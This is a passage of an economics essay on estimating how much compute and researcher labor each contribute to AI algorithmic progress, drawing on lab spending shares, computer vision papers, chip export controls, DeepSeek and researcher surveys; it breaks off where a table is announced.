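Labor's share also affects how we should interpret reports that AI makes researchers more productive. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers estimate that AI has made them four times as productive over a period when the index rose 16 points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, and they note that labor is only one input to research. If labor's elasticity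 is one third, a fourfold gain in labor productivity raises research effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point.

Their other method for estimating this effect uses the agents' share directly. They treat effective AI labor as C^η · I, where C is the exponential of the index, I is research inference compute, and η measures how much better each unit of inference becomes as models improve. One more point on the index raises research effort by roughly η times the agents' share of spending. Older estimates put η between 0.15 and 0.3. Agents would need about half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold at the top of that range, and even the whole budget would barely be enough at the bottom. The calculation is only a rough guide because it leaves out improvements that make agents cheaper to run, and its values of η combine two studies of different tasks and models. But it shows why the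 agents' share is worth knowing, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on it.

### What another chip really costs

The theorem needs the cost to a lab of one more chip or researcher, while accounts record what the lab paid for the ones it has. Let m_K be the ratio of the true cost of another unit of compute to its recorded price, and m_L the same ratio for labor. The correct relationship is

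ε_K/ε_L = (m_K/m_L) · (p · K)/(w · L)

If compute and researchers both cost 50% more than the accounts show, their spending shares are still correct. But if the accounts miss a larger fraction of one input's cost, the other input's share will be too high.

Rationed chips can make m_K much larger than 1. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, provides some of the best evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, the company told investors that it had consistently been short of compute and couldn't meet customer demand. A chip that Anthropic uses for an experiment therefore can't earn money from those customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion, almost seven times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. The next customer may be worth less than the average one, and Anthropic also pays fees to its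 sales partners, so suppose another dollar of serving compute would have earned only $3. Every dollar of research compute then cost Anthropic $3, and a recorded compute share of 0.67 implies an elasticity of 0.86. Labor's elasticity would be 0.14 rather than 0.33, so Ho and Whitfill should divide by seven instead of three.

The contracts complicate this further. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and owes many suppliers a minimum payment whether it uses the chips or not, so this year's spending partly reflects last year's forecast. If the forecast was too low, another chip is worth more than its price. If it was too high, the lab will run experiments that it wouldn't have paid for separately. Anthropic also says that compute bought at short notice usually costs more per unit. In that case, the average price in its accounts is lower than the price of the last chip, which is the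 price the theorem uses.

Leaving out stock pay understates spending on labor. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's projected $5 billion loss for 2024 excluded equity-based compensation, and The Decoder mentions the same omission in OpenAI's later forecasts. If the $700 million for salaries also excludes stock, and including it would double that figure, compute's share falls from 0.59 to 0.42. Stock should be valued at what it was worth when the lab offered it, because a later sharp rise in the share price makes past hires look much more expensive than managers knew they would be.

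The hiring costs that could bias Whitfill and Wu's estimate matter here too. If they add 50% to the price of another researcher, and chips cost what the accounts say, a compute share of 0.67 implies an elasticity of 0.57. For Anthropic in 2026, the shortage of chips seems likely to matter more than hiring costs. Hiring costs would probably matter more for a lab that has spare chips and is trying to double its staff.

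Labs also spend money now for research they will do later. They may hire people they can't yet use well, because they expect more chips next year or want to keep rivals from hiring them. If a third of staff spending is for future work, excluding it raises a compute share of 0.67 to 0.75 for this year's research. Experiments can be investments too, since they produce data and tools that researchers reuse. The theorem applies only if spending and the effort it buys fall in the same period, so the amortized research costs that Epoch AI took from OpenAI's accounts need adjusting first.

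### Agents in the compute budget

Agents also change the shares, because the compute that runs them counts as labor. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on researchers and $2 billion on research compute, including $500 million to run agents. ε_K is 0.67 if all the compute is counted as experiment compute, but 0.50 if the agents' portion is counted as labor. The second method raises the return to labor alone by half at a given r.

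Spending on agents may already be large enough to matter. OpenAI reports that its median researcher uses more than $600 of inference a day, which is over $150,000 across 250 working days at API prices. OpenAI's own cost is lower, but it is no longer trivial next to a salary. Anthropic's accounts don't separate spending on compute from spending on labor, because the figure of $5.93 billion combines final training runs (training compute in the terms used here), experiments (research compute) and Anthropic's own use of Claude (mostly labor).

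Even a correct labor share gives only the combined effect of 1% more people and 1% more agents, not the effect of adding agents alone. If a lab spends 33% of its research budget on people and 17% on agents, 1% more agents raises research effort by only 0.17%. Agents could take over more of the work as they improve, and the old shares would then no longer apply.

### Any σ fits one year's shares

The same limitation applies to compute and labor as a whole. For a CES function, the ratio of compute's share to labor's share is γ/(1−γ) · (K/L)^ρ. If we measure both inputs in units that make today's K and L equal to 1, this ratio no longer depends on ρ. A compute share of two thirds then means γ is two thirds, whatever σ is. The following forecasts for extra labor with fixed compute all start from that share.

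| σ | Research effort, labor ×2 | Research effort, labor ×100 | Compute's elasticity after labor ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 4.64 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 16.0 | 0.17 |

For a lab deciding whether to double its staff, labor's spending share alone gives a good forecast. After a hundredfold increase in labor, forecasts differ by more than a factor of ten depending on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. Dividing the return by three is right at today's mix, but stays right only if σ is exactly 1. If σ is 2, labor's elasticity rises toward 1 as the number of agents grows, and the division gradually becomes unnecessary. If σ is 0.5, labor's elasticity falls toward zero, and dividing by three leaves the estimated return far too high.

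### What a series of shares would add

Spending shares from several years would provide some evidence on σ. If technology doesn't change, the ratio of compute spending to labor spending grows at σ − 1 times the growth rate of wages relative to compute prices. If relative wages rise 1.7-fold a year and compute's share starts at 0.67, after three years the share would be 0.91 if σ is 2 and 0.47 if σ is 0.5, a difference large enough that it could be detected even with rough accounts.

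Because technology changes, the impossibility theorem would still apply to a single lab's record. But the series would be much better than the constant ratio of research to training compute that Whitfill and Wu had to assume. With data from enough labs, economists could also remove the trends that all the labs share.

A series of spending shares would improve the measurement of research effort even if σ remained unknown. The share-weighted average holds at every moment for any production function, provided the shares are up to date. In the earlier example, compute grows 49-fold and labor 13-fold in three years. If σ is 0.5, compute's share falls from 0.67 to 0.35. Weighting the two inputs by the average of their starting and final shares gives a 26-fold rise in research effort, close to the exact 25-fold. Using the starting shares throughout would give a 32-fold rise.

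No frontier lab has published such a series. Denain and Wu describe stock market filings as their best source so far, but they have data for only one period each from MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI's total R&D spending is available for 2024 and 2025, but outsiders have a breakdown only for 2024. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's 2024 documents forecast $5 billion for research and $10 billion for training in 2026, but a forecast made two years ahead can't replace actual spending figures.

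The theorem requires experiment compute as a share of all research spending, including staff, so a split of compute between experiments and final runs isn't enough either. Epoch AI can separate staff costs from R&D compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, but not at Anthropic. The labs may not keep their accounts in this form. All of Anthropic's workloads share a single pool of compute, and the same chips can train a test model in the morning and run coding agents in the afternoon. To publish the shares, a lab would have to record how its chips were used as well as their cost.

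## Comparing projects, labs and countries with different mixes of inputs

Compute and staff rise together at a growing lab, but at any one time some teams have far more compute per researcher than others. Comparing these teams can avoid the collinearity and the changes in technology that make historical records hard to interpret. If one of two equally able teams has ten times as much compute and makes an advance 1.4 times as large, λε_K is about 0.15.

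It is hard to find teams that differ only in their mix of inputs. Funders and managers give better researchers more compute, so comparisons attribute some of the effect of talent to compute. Ideas also spread, so a team with few chips benefits from experiments that other teams ran, which makes compute look less important than it is. These two biases have opposite signs, and their sizes depend on whether we compare projects, labs or countries.

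### Computer vision papers

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) covers 151 deep learning models from papers published between 2012 and 2021. Each model did one of two standard tasks, either sorting photographs from the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 classes or finding objects in pictures from the MS COCO dataset. The regressions use 96 models for the first task and 40 for the second.

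They measured compute as the number of operations in a model's final training run. To measure labor, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict citations and journal rankings from the authors' records. The network had to compress all the information about a paper's authors into a single number, which they used as the measure of the team's human capital. On papers not used in training, this number explained more than 55% of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as past citations.

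They measured progress as improvement over the baseline models the field was using. A rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%, for example, raises the odds of a correct answer from 3 to 4, which counts as growth of ln(4/3), or 0.29. They regressed the log of this growth on the logs of compute and human capital, with a constant for each year to account for the state of the art, which all teams shared. In the notation used here, the coefficients on compute and human capital are λε_K and λε_L, respectively. Standard errors are in brackets.

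| | λε_K (compute) | λε_L (human capital) | Implied ε_K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.111 (0.021) | 0.246 (0.086) | 0.31 |
| Object detection | 0.246 (0.106) | 0.352 (0.165) | 0.41 |
| Both tasks pooled | 0.145 (0.022) | 0.278 (0.088) | 0.34 |

In the pooled data, doubling compute is associated with an 11% larger advance, and doubling human capital with a 21% larger one. Adding a time trend widens the range of ε_K to 0.29–0.44. Labor's elasticity is then between 0.56 and 0.71, and the top of that range is just below the 0.72 needed for progress to accelerate with fixed compute in the earlier Cobb-Douglas example.

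To estimate σ, Besiroglu and colleagues added the squared log ratio of the inputs, as in Kmenta's approximation. Projects suit this method much better than labs, because compute varied by more than four orders of magnitude among projects. In 10,000 random resamples of the data for each model, the estimates clustered tightly around 1, and slightly above 1 for the larger samples. Their formula holds only if the two elasticities add up to 1, but the pooled estimates add up to only 0.42. Correcting this would multiply ρ by 0.42 and bring σ even closer to 1. For example, an estimate of 1.20 would become 1.08.

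The study measured training compute, T, instead of research compute, K, so it doesn't directly provide the evidence that was missing from the four-lab price regression. A team that trained last year's design with ten times the compute would get a more accurate model without any new algorithm, and the study's regression would count the gain as progress due to compute. The estimate of σ has the same problem. It describes how well a skilled team can match the accuracy of a bigger training run, which may differ from how well it can learn the same things from fewer experiments.

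The scale for human capital is also arbitrary. Besiroglu and colleagues concede that it has no natural unit. The choice of zero point matters even more, because elasticities depend on percentage changes. If we added the average score to every team's score, a typical percentage difference between teams would halve and the coefficient on human capital would roughly double. The pooled ε_K would fall from 0.34 to about 0.21, even though the teams and their results had not changed.

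Even a perfect scale would capture only the talent that shows up in publication records. Suppose teams with ten times the compute would have made 15% larger advances even without it, because they were better in ways the records don't show. The true λε_K would then be 0.084 instead of 0.145, and ε_K would be 0.23. Selection probably biases the coefficient further upward, since the sample includes only papers that reported enough detail to estimate their compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues suspect that the teams behind such papers used more compute and used it better. Random errors in the compute estimates would bias the coefficient downward.

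Every team started from baseline designs that others had developed, often with a lot of compute, and the regression does not count that earlier compute. Because it omits these spillovers between projects, it can estimate the effect of giving one project more compute, but not the effect on the whole field of giving every project more.

The data end in 2021, before most of the growth that makes the question pressing. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a cost-minimizing firm would spend 29–44% of its research budget on compute, but OpenAI's share in 2024 was 59–75%, according to its accounts. Research on language models may need more compute than research on computer vision. A σ somewhat above 1 could also explain the gap, since a hundredfold rise in compute per researcher would raise the share from 34% to 67% if σ were 1.4. A new version of the study would also have to measure the work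 of coding agents, which doesn't appear in the authors' publication records.

### An elasticity taken from industry accounts

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) take compute's elasticity from the 2017 US accounts for scientific research and development services. Employees received about 80% of the value this industry added, so they set compute's elasticity at the remaining 0.20. They avoid estimating it from AI data because, as Marschak and Andrews warned, managers adjust inputs to what they learn about productivity.

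With the elasticity fixed, they fit a Cobb-Douglas function to about five decades of data on AI papers, patents and benchmark scores, estimating only average productivity for each series. The fit is fairly good, with an R² between 0.66 and 0.93. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing power doubled about every two. If labor stays constant, an elasticity of 0.20 reproduces this ratio, because each doubling of compute raises output by 15%, and five such increases double it.

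But series that all rise smoothly over time test the elasticity only weakly. The model assumes that researchers' productivity had no trend. If it rose by 2% a year, and labor again stayed constant, an elasticity of 0.14 would fit the ten-year doubling equally well. Benchmark scores also improved much faster than papers or patents, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing power rose, so the compute available to AI researchers grew faster than their series shows. If that compute doubled every six months, as the compute for the largest training runs did between 2010 and 2022, an elasticity of 0.20 would imply that output doubled every 2.5 years. Such fast growth is plausible, but assuming it means choosing the input series partly by how well it explains the output.

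The industry they use is also much broader than AI, so its spending shares may differ from those of a lab that trains large models. The choice greatly affects the return to labor. The next table combines each value of ε_K with Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI.

| Source of ε_K | ε_K | Return to labor alone |
|---|---|---|
| US research services, 2017 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Computer vision papers, 2012–2021 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
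| OpenAI's spending, 2024 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

OpenAI's spending is the most relevant of the three to frontier labs, for all the problems with its accounts.

### A chess program with uneven inputs

A single project can also provide useful variation if its inputs fluctuate. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test changes on a shared platform. They had 255 measurements of the program's efficiency between 2013 and 2024, and used the number of tests completed per day as the research input.

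Because testing didn't track efficiency closely, they could estimate both exponents, which they couldn't do for US productivity. They found λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07, and a return to research of 0.83. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of testing would have given a return of 2.4, almost three times as high.

But each test requires both a programmer's idea and computer time, so the estimate is again of the combined return to labor and compute. Counting the programmers who submit changes might provide a separate data series for labor. The number of tests also probably rises when a new approach looks promising. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrumental variable to correct for this but didn't find one.

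### What 36 innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) starts from ideas that had worked instead of comparing teams. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, from Meta, or DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, it estimates the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. Sorted by size, the estimates have the following distribution.

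| Operations used in the original paper | Innovations |
|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 |
| Under 10^20 | 5 |
| 10^20 to 10^21 | 4 |
| 10^21 to 10^22 | 6 |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | 5 |
| Over 10^23 | 7 |

Among the innovations that used more than negligible compute, the largest amount was about 200,000 times the smallest. The transformer is near the bottom of this range, at 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. Most of the innovations with negligible compute are faster ways of doing the same calculation or of spreading it across chips. Researchers could check these without training whole models, but they needed a lot of hardware for a short time, in one case equivalent to about 480 H100 chips. A lab's research compute therefore has two dimensions, the total number of operations and the number of chips available at once, which K combines into one.

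The compute used per innovation, again leaving out the negligible cases, grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), while training compute grew 4- to 5-fold. In logs, experiments grew about 0.6 times as fast as training runs, roughly halfway between the two assumptions in Whitfill and Wu's regressions. If experiments had to grow at 0.6 times the rate of training runs, neither of their estimates would be reliable, because the formula derived earlier would give a negative σ.

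However, researchers may have needed much more or much less compute than they used. In Barnett's data, researchers with more hardware used more operations, so the trend may reflect growing budgets more than growing requirements. With less compute, they could have run smaller tests and stopped unpromising ones earlier. On the other hand, published papers omit failed experiments and preliminary work, and other groups often ran the larger tests that showed an innovation still worked at scale. The data also exclude the earlier research behind each innovation.

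Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations would have been possible even if no project had used more compute than it took to train GPT-2. But that half may account for much more or much less than half of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains to two advances, the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws. The cap would have allowed the transformer but not the scaling laws, which describe how to balance model size against the amount of training text and took about 10^23 operations to develop. Barnett suggests measuring how much compute each innovation saves. Adding the number and experience of the people who worked on each one would make the catalog a dataset like the one for computer vision, but covering experiments instead of final training runs.

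### Universities and companies

Academic researchers usually have much less compute than researchers in industry, so the two groups are an obvious comparison. Barnett classifies 7 of the 36 innovations as academic, including FlashAttention and AdamW, a widely used method for adjusting a network's weights during training. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the median academic one used about a thirtieth as much as the median industrial one. Part of this gap arises because the academic innovations are about two years older on average, which accounts for a factor of about five at the rate compute grew across the catalog.

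Estimating compute's elasticity from this comparison would require knowing the number of researchers in each group, which the catalog doesn't include. Suppose that λ = 1, that research effort is Cobb-Douglas, and that each industry researcher has 30 times as much compute as each academic. Seven academic innovations and 29 industrial ones would then imply an ε_K of 0.42 if the two groups are equally large, or 0.89 if there are five times as many academics.

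Talent also isn't divided evenly between the groups. If companies hire the academics who are best at using large amounts of compute, those people account for some of industry's lead. The sample is also biased, because it starts from models built by two companies, and Barnett notes that developers tend to cite their own organization's work. Academic ideas may be missing simply because no company tested them at scale.

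Companies use academic methods, and academics build on models that companies trained. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) traced innovations in language models to the organizations that first published them, then recorded which of the ten largest documented models used each one. Such data could show how much of each group's progress came from ideas developed elsewhere, though they would miss anything that companies kept secret.

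### Chip controls as a shock to compute

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The controls are the closest thing to a natural experiment on compute, because the government imposed them to slow Chinese AI, not in response to how well one lab's research was going. They also left the number of researchers unchanged, at least at first.

Economists would normally analyse such an event with a difference-in-differences comparison. They would measure how the pace of progress changed at Chinese labs after the controls and subtract the change at American labs, which removes anything that affected both. Writing Δ for the change from before to after, the comparison rests on

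Δ ln g_A (China) − Δ ln g_A (US) = λε_K · [Δ ln K (China) − Δ ln K (US)]

This comparison is valid only if labor, the ease of finding improvements and the effect of past progress would have changed equally in both countries without the controls. Several years of data from before the controls would make that assumption easier to judge. The comparison also requires knowing how much the controls reduced compute, which is hard to establish.

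The first controls covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and Nvidia responded by selling almost identical chips, the A800 and H800, with slower connections (*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). Slow connections are a problem mainly when many chips work on one model, so this change probably affected large training runs more than small experiments. According to a timeline in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025), the US barred exports of the A800 and H800 in October 2023 and the weaker H20 in April 2025. It later allowed exports of the H200 to approved customers. Access to compute therefore changed several times by uncertain amounts, and the effect on each lab depended on which chips it had bought and when.

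*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Chinese firms also stockpiled chips and used foreign ones through the cloud. A lab that bought enough chips before the controls took effect may not run short for years. The database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10–20% of China's AI computing power, and the controls may have made owners more secretive. We therefore have poor data on compute at the labs we need to measure for this comparison.

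The controls may have changed the amount of research labor too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which the affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents. Those firms are not AI labs, but if AI labs responded by hiring more researchers, the comparison would combine the effects of less compute and more labor.

Spillovers are probably the largest problem, because Chinese labs can read American papers. Suppose the controls cut growth in Chinese research compute from 3.7-fold to 2-fold a year while American growth continued as before. After two years, Chinese labs would have 29% of the compute they would otherwise have had. If λε_K is 0.67, their own research would proceed at 44% of its normal pace. But if half of their progress normally came from foreign ideas, their total progress would fall only to 72% of its normal pace, and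 the comparison would give a λε_K of 0.27 instead of 0.67.

The nearest published design is in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), which counts how many forks, or copies, developers made of GitHub projects each week around four dates when US policy changed. It compares projects related to language models with other projects, and infers developers' regions from the time of day. Forks can measure developers' interest in AI software, but they don't measure algorithmic progress, and a few weeks is too short for a shortage of chips to affect research.

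### What DeepSeek does and doesn't show

Public discussion has mostly relied on one lab, DeepSeek. Josephson reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, compared with 30.8 million hours on the more powerful H100 for the largest version of Llama 3.1. The comparison suggests that a company facing chip controls could train a strong model with about an eleventh of the chip time.

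Chip time for a final run measures T, however, not the number of experiments or researchers DeepSeek needed to make the run so efficient. Barnett's catalog suggests that DeepSeek's researchers used substantial compute for experiments and didn't rely on cleverness alone. Of the eight innovations that used the most compute, four came from DeepSeek, each taking between 0.9 and 1.7 × 10^23 operations, although DeepSeek may rank so high partly because it reports its work in unusual detail.

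Much of the other compute behind DeepSeek-V3 belonged to other organizations. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for the model, 12 came from outside DeepSeek. One was an early form of multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several words ahead. An industrial team in the United States and France used 3.85 × 10^23 operations to develop it, more than were used for any other innovation in the catalog.

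The timing of the controls also weakens the case. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023, and any chips that DeepSeek had stockpiled would have further delayed the controls' effect. The model came out in December 2024, so the shortage may have been much milder than one would expect from the dates of the controls.

DeepSeek is also famous because it succeeded. Suppose the controls halved algorithmic efficiency at each of ten similar Chinese labs, and that efficiency normally varies between labs with a standard deviation of 0.5 in logs. On average, the best of the ten would be about 2.2 times as efficient as a typical lab in the group, enough to offset the halving. To measure the effect of the controls, we'd also need results from the other nine labs.

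Josephson expects export controls to slow progress because DeepSeek's most useful innovations work best at large scale, but Barnett thinks China's existing hardware is probably sufficient for algorithmic research at its current scale. He adds that limits could matter more by 2028, when a typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100 chips if the trends continue. They disagree largely about how much compute researchers need, as opposed to how much they use, and DeepSeek's success doesn't resolve the question.

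### Too few labs for the standard remedy

Economists have a standard way to deal with firms that use more inputs because they are more productive. *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators* (Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer, 2015) sets out a widely used version. A firm's managers know how productive it is, and this affects how much they buy of inputs such as electricity or materials. An economist who knows the firm's capital and labor can therefore infer its unobserved productivity from those purchases.

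The method has two steps. The first fits output as a flexible function of capital, labor and the additional input, which separates productivity from random noise. The second assumes that this year's productivity is a function of last year's, plus a surprise, and finds the output elasticities that make the surprise unrelated to inputs the firm had already chosen.

Both steps need data from many firms. In the first, even a cubic function of three variables has 20 coefficients, and Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations from four labs. Economists typically apply these methods to hundreds or thousands of factories. It is also unclear which purchase would reveal an AI lab's productivity, since a more productive lab might want more compute but be unable to buy it. Finally, the method treats productivity as the firm's own, but much of a lab's hidden productivity may come from ideas that rivals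 recently published.

There are more research projects than labs, but each of the computer vision models appears only once, and the second step requires at least two observations of the same unit. Following research groups across several papers would provide these observations, if the groups reported the compute they used for experiments as well as for the final model.

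## Asking researchers, and reasoning from extreme cases

People who work in the labs have watched projects wait for chips and chips wait for code. They may therefore know how much each input matters even if no dataset records it. An economist can ask them how much faster or slower their research would go with a different amount of compute. If research effort is Cobb-Douglas, the answer converts directly into an exponent:

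λε_K = ln(change in speed) / ln(change in compute)

The λ appears because people notice the pace of progress, which depends on F^λ.

### What ten times the compute would do

The best-known answer comes from Sholto Douglas, who was working on Google DeepMind's Gemini models when he appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024. Dwarkesh Patel asked how much more effective he would be with ten times as many chips for experiments. Douglas guessed that the Gemini program would go about five times faster. Patel called this an elasticity of 0.5, apparently dividing five by ten, but the elasticity is the exponent, ln 5/ln 10, or 0.70. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times as many chips would have made the program only 3.2 times faster.

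Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes this answer to support its claim that labs are short of compute for experiments, not of researchers. The answer can't show that on its own, because Patel didn't ask Douglas about a tenfold increase in staff. If λ is 1, an exponent of 0.70 for compute leaves 0.30 for labor, and ten times the researchers would double the pace, but if λ is 0.7, more researchers would add nothing. In the same conversation, Trenton Bricken of Anthropic said that a lack of engineers was a big bottleneck for his team, which studies what happens inside models, so the exponent probably differs a lot between teams. Douglas may also have been thinking of larger final training runs, which improve models without improving algorithms.

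Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed that cutting a lab's compute to a fifth would roughly halve the pace of algorithmic progress, which implies an exponent of 0.43. His own formula uses 0.5, which gives a slowdown of 2.2 times for the same cut. He gets 0.43 from the survey behind AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. Another estimate, based on guesses and a few poll questions, is that researchers would work 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute, which implies an exponent of 0.40.

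We need λ to compare these numbers with the 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill use for ε_K. Douglas's 0.70 matches their value if λ is about 1, and Greenblatt's 0.43 matches it if λ is 0.64. The λ of 1.40 from published papers fits neither estimate, because with an ε_K of 0.67 it implies that ten times the compute would make research almost nine times faster.

Greenblatt also gives exponents for labor, so his guesses imply a value for λ. He puts the exponent on researchers' thinking speed at 0.5 and the exponent on extra researchers working in parallel at half that, 0.25. Adding his 0.5 for compute to the 0.25 gives a λ of 0.75 and an ε_K of 0.67, the same as Ho and Whitfill's. The values he derives from the AI 2027 survey, 0.43 for compute and 0.32 for parallel labor, also give a λ of 0.75, with an ε_K of 0.57. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose round numbers and people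 in this debate read each other's work.

Douglas imagined more compute and Greenblatt imagined less, and if σ isn't 1, that difference affects the apparent exponent. With equal shares, λ = 1 and σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in compute gives an apparent exponent of 0.26, while a cut to a fifth gives 0.68. With σ = 2, the same changes give 0.64 and 0.40. The two men's answers resemble the second pair, but they had different labs in mind and Greenblatt assumed a Cobb-Douglas function. Asking one person both questions would be more informative.

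### Nine hundred times the labor

Other interviewers have asked about labor instead. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplied labor by 900. Compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate, and the copies ran on additional chips. The researchers estimated how long several years of normal progress would take under these conditions. The table's last column converts each speed-up into an exponent on labor by dividing its natural log by ln 900.

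| Researcher | Normal progress | Time with AI copies | Speed-up | Implied λε_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2–2.5 | 0.10–0.13 |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 | 0.13–0.18 |
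| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10 | 0.24–0.34 |

With a λ of 1 and a labor share of one third, 900 times the labor would speed up research 9.7 times. Most of the researchers' answers are lower, but they were estimating progress in AI capabilities, and part of that comes from larger training runs, which the copies don't speed up. If algorithms and training compute normally contribute equally, algorithms would have to improve 5.7 times as fast for capabilities to improve 3.3 times as fast.

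Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. They disagreed about the extent to which better research could get around it, and especially about replacing large experiments with small ones. Researcher 1 thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed up the experimental work by 5%, researcher 5 said 15–20%, and researcher 3 said tenfold. One interviewee warned that some techniques work only in large models. Training on human feedback, for example, might not improve GPT-2 even though it works for GPT-4. The same uncertainty about x, how far results from small runs can be extrapolated, left Whitfill and Wu with two opposite estimates of σ.

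The answers don't determine σ either. If compute and labor have equal shares and λ is 1, speed-ups of 2 and 20 imply a σ of 0.50 and 0.93, respectively. If compute's share is two thirds instead, they imply 0.64 and 1.15. Forethought found the five researchers through its authors' professional networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. They were also answering about a hypothetical lab, and researcher 4 gave "very wide bars".

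### Three questions for managers

Managers should find it easier to imagine a lab with twice the staff, because many have recently run one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking them how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. Asking would cost much less than randomizing the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues don't work out what the answers would imply, but the algebra is short.

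The answer about doubling both inputs gives λ. Research effort has constant returns to scale, so doubling both doubles F and multiplies the pace by 2^λ. If a manager expects 60% more progress, λ is log₂ 1.6, or 0.68. Raising the other two answers to the power 1/λ converts them from pace to research effort. Call the results F_K for doubled compute and F_L for doubled labor. If we choose units so that K, L and F all equal 1 today, the weight γ equals ε_K, and the CES function gives

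F_K^ρ = γ · 2^ρ + (1−γ)

F_L^ρ = γ + (1−γ) · 2^ρ

Adding the two equations removes γ:

F_K^ρ + F_L^ρ = 1 + 2^ρ

We can solve this for ρ and then use the first equation to find γ. Three answers therefore identify the unknowns λ, ε_K and σ without data on wages, chip prices or algorithmic efficiency.

Managers would find it hard to answer precisely enough. If labor and compute have equal shares, F_K and F_L both equal ((1 + 2^ρ)/2)^(1/ρ). Doubling either input therefore raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if σ is 1, and by 50% if the inputs are perfect substitutes. A manager would have to distinguish a 33% increase from a 41% increase to say whether labor and compute are strong complements (σ = 0.5) or neither complements nor substitutes (σ = 1).

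Three sets of made-up answers show how much small differences matter.

| Labor doubled | Compute doubled | Both doubled | λ | ε_K | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20% | +30% | +60% | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| +20% | +35% | +60% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 1.19 |
| +20% | +30% | +70% | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Changing one answer by five percentage points moves σ from one side of 1 to the other but hardly changes ε_K. The survey would therefore be a decent check on spending shares but a poor measure of substitution. As in the three-team trial described earlier, we can compare the joint speed-up with the product of the two single ones. The joint speed-up is 1.6 in both rows, while the product is 1.56 in the first and 1.62 in the second. Few managers would claim that their estimates are precise enough to distinguish 1.62 from 1.6.

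Averaging the answers of 25 managers would reduce random errors fivefold but wouldn't remove errors they share. For example, managers who compete for chips have a reason to exaggerate what more chips would do. Asking about tenfold changes would help more, because the effects of such changes depend much more on σ. The same equation applies, with 10 in place of 2, but the managers would again be guessing about labs they have never run.

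The questions should also state how long the manager has to adjust. In the first month, twice as many researchers would mostly lengthen the queue for chips. After a year, they might have redesigned their experiments to use fewer chips.

### A ceiling borrowed from manufacturing

Epoch AI borrowed Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing. At that elasticity, when wages rise relative to the cost of capital, manufacturers replace some labor, but not enough to stop labor's share of costs from rising.

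Epoch AI's researchers used this number to argue that AI research might soon run short of compute once it is automated. As *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes them, they argued only that inputs are often complements elsewhere in the economy and that this should inform expectations about AI, not that a lab resembles a factory.

A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. For any negative ρ, L^ρ shrinks to zero as labor grows without limit. The labor term then disappears from the CES function, leaving

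F = γ^(1/ρ) · K

With equal shares, research effort therefore cannot exceed 0.5^(1/ρ) times its present level, which is about 6 times at ρ = −0.4 and 32 times at ρ = −0.2. In the essay that quotes Epoch AI, Tom Davidson assumes equal shares throughout, but the ceiling is much lower if compute's share is two thirds. The table below also gives the labor needed to get halfway to the equal-share ceiling.

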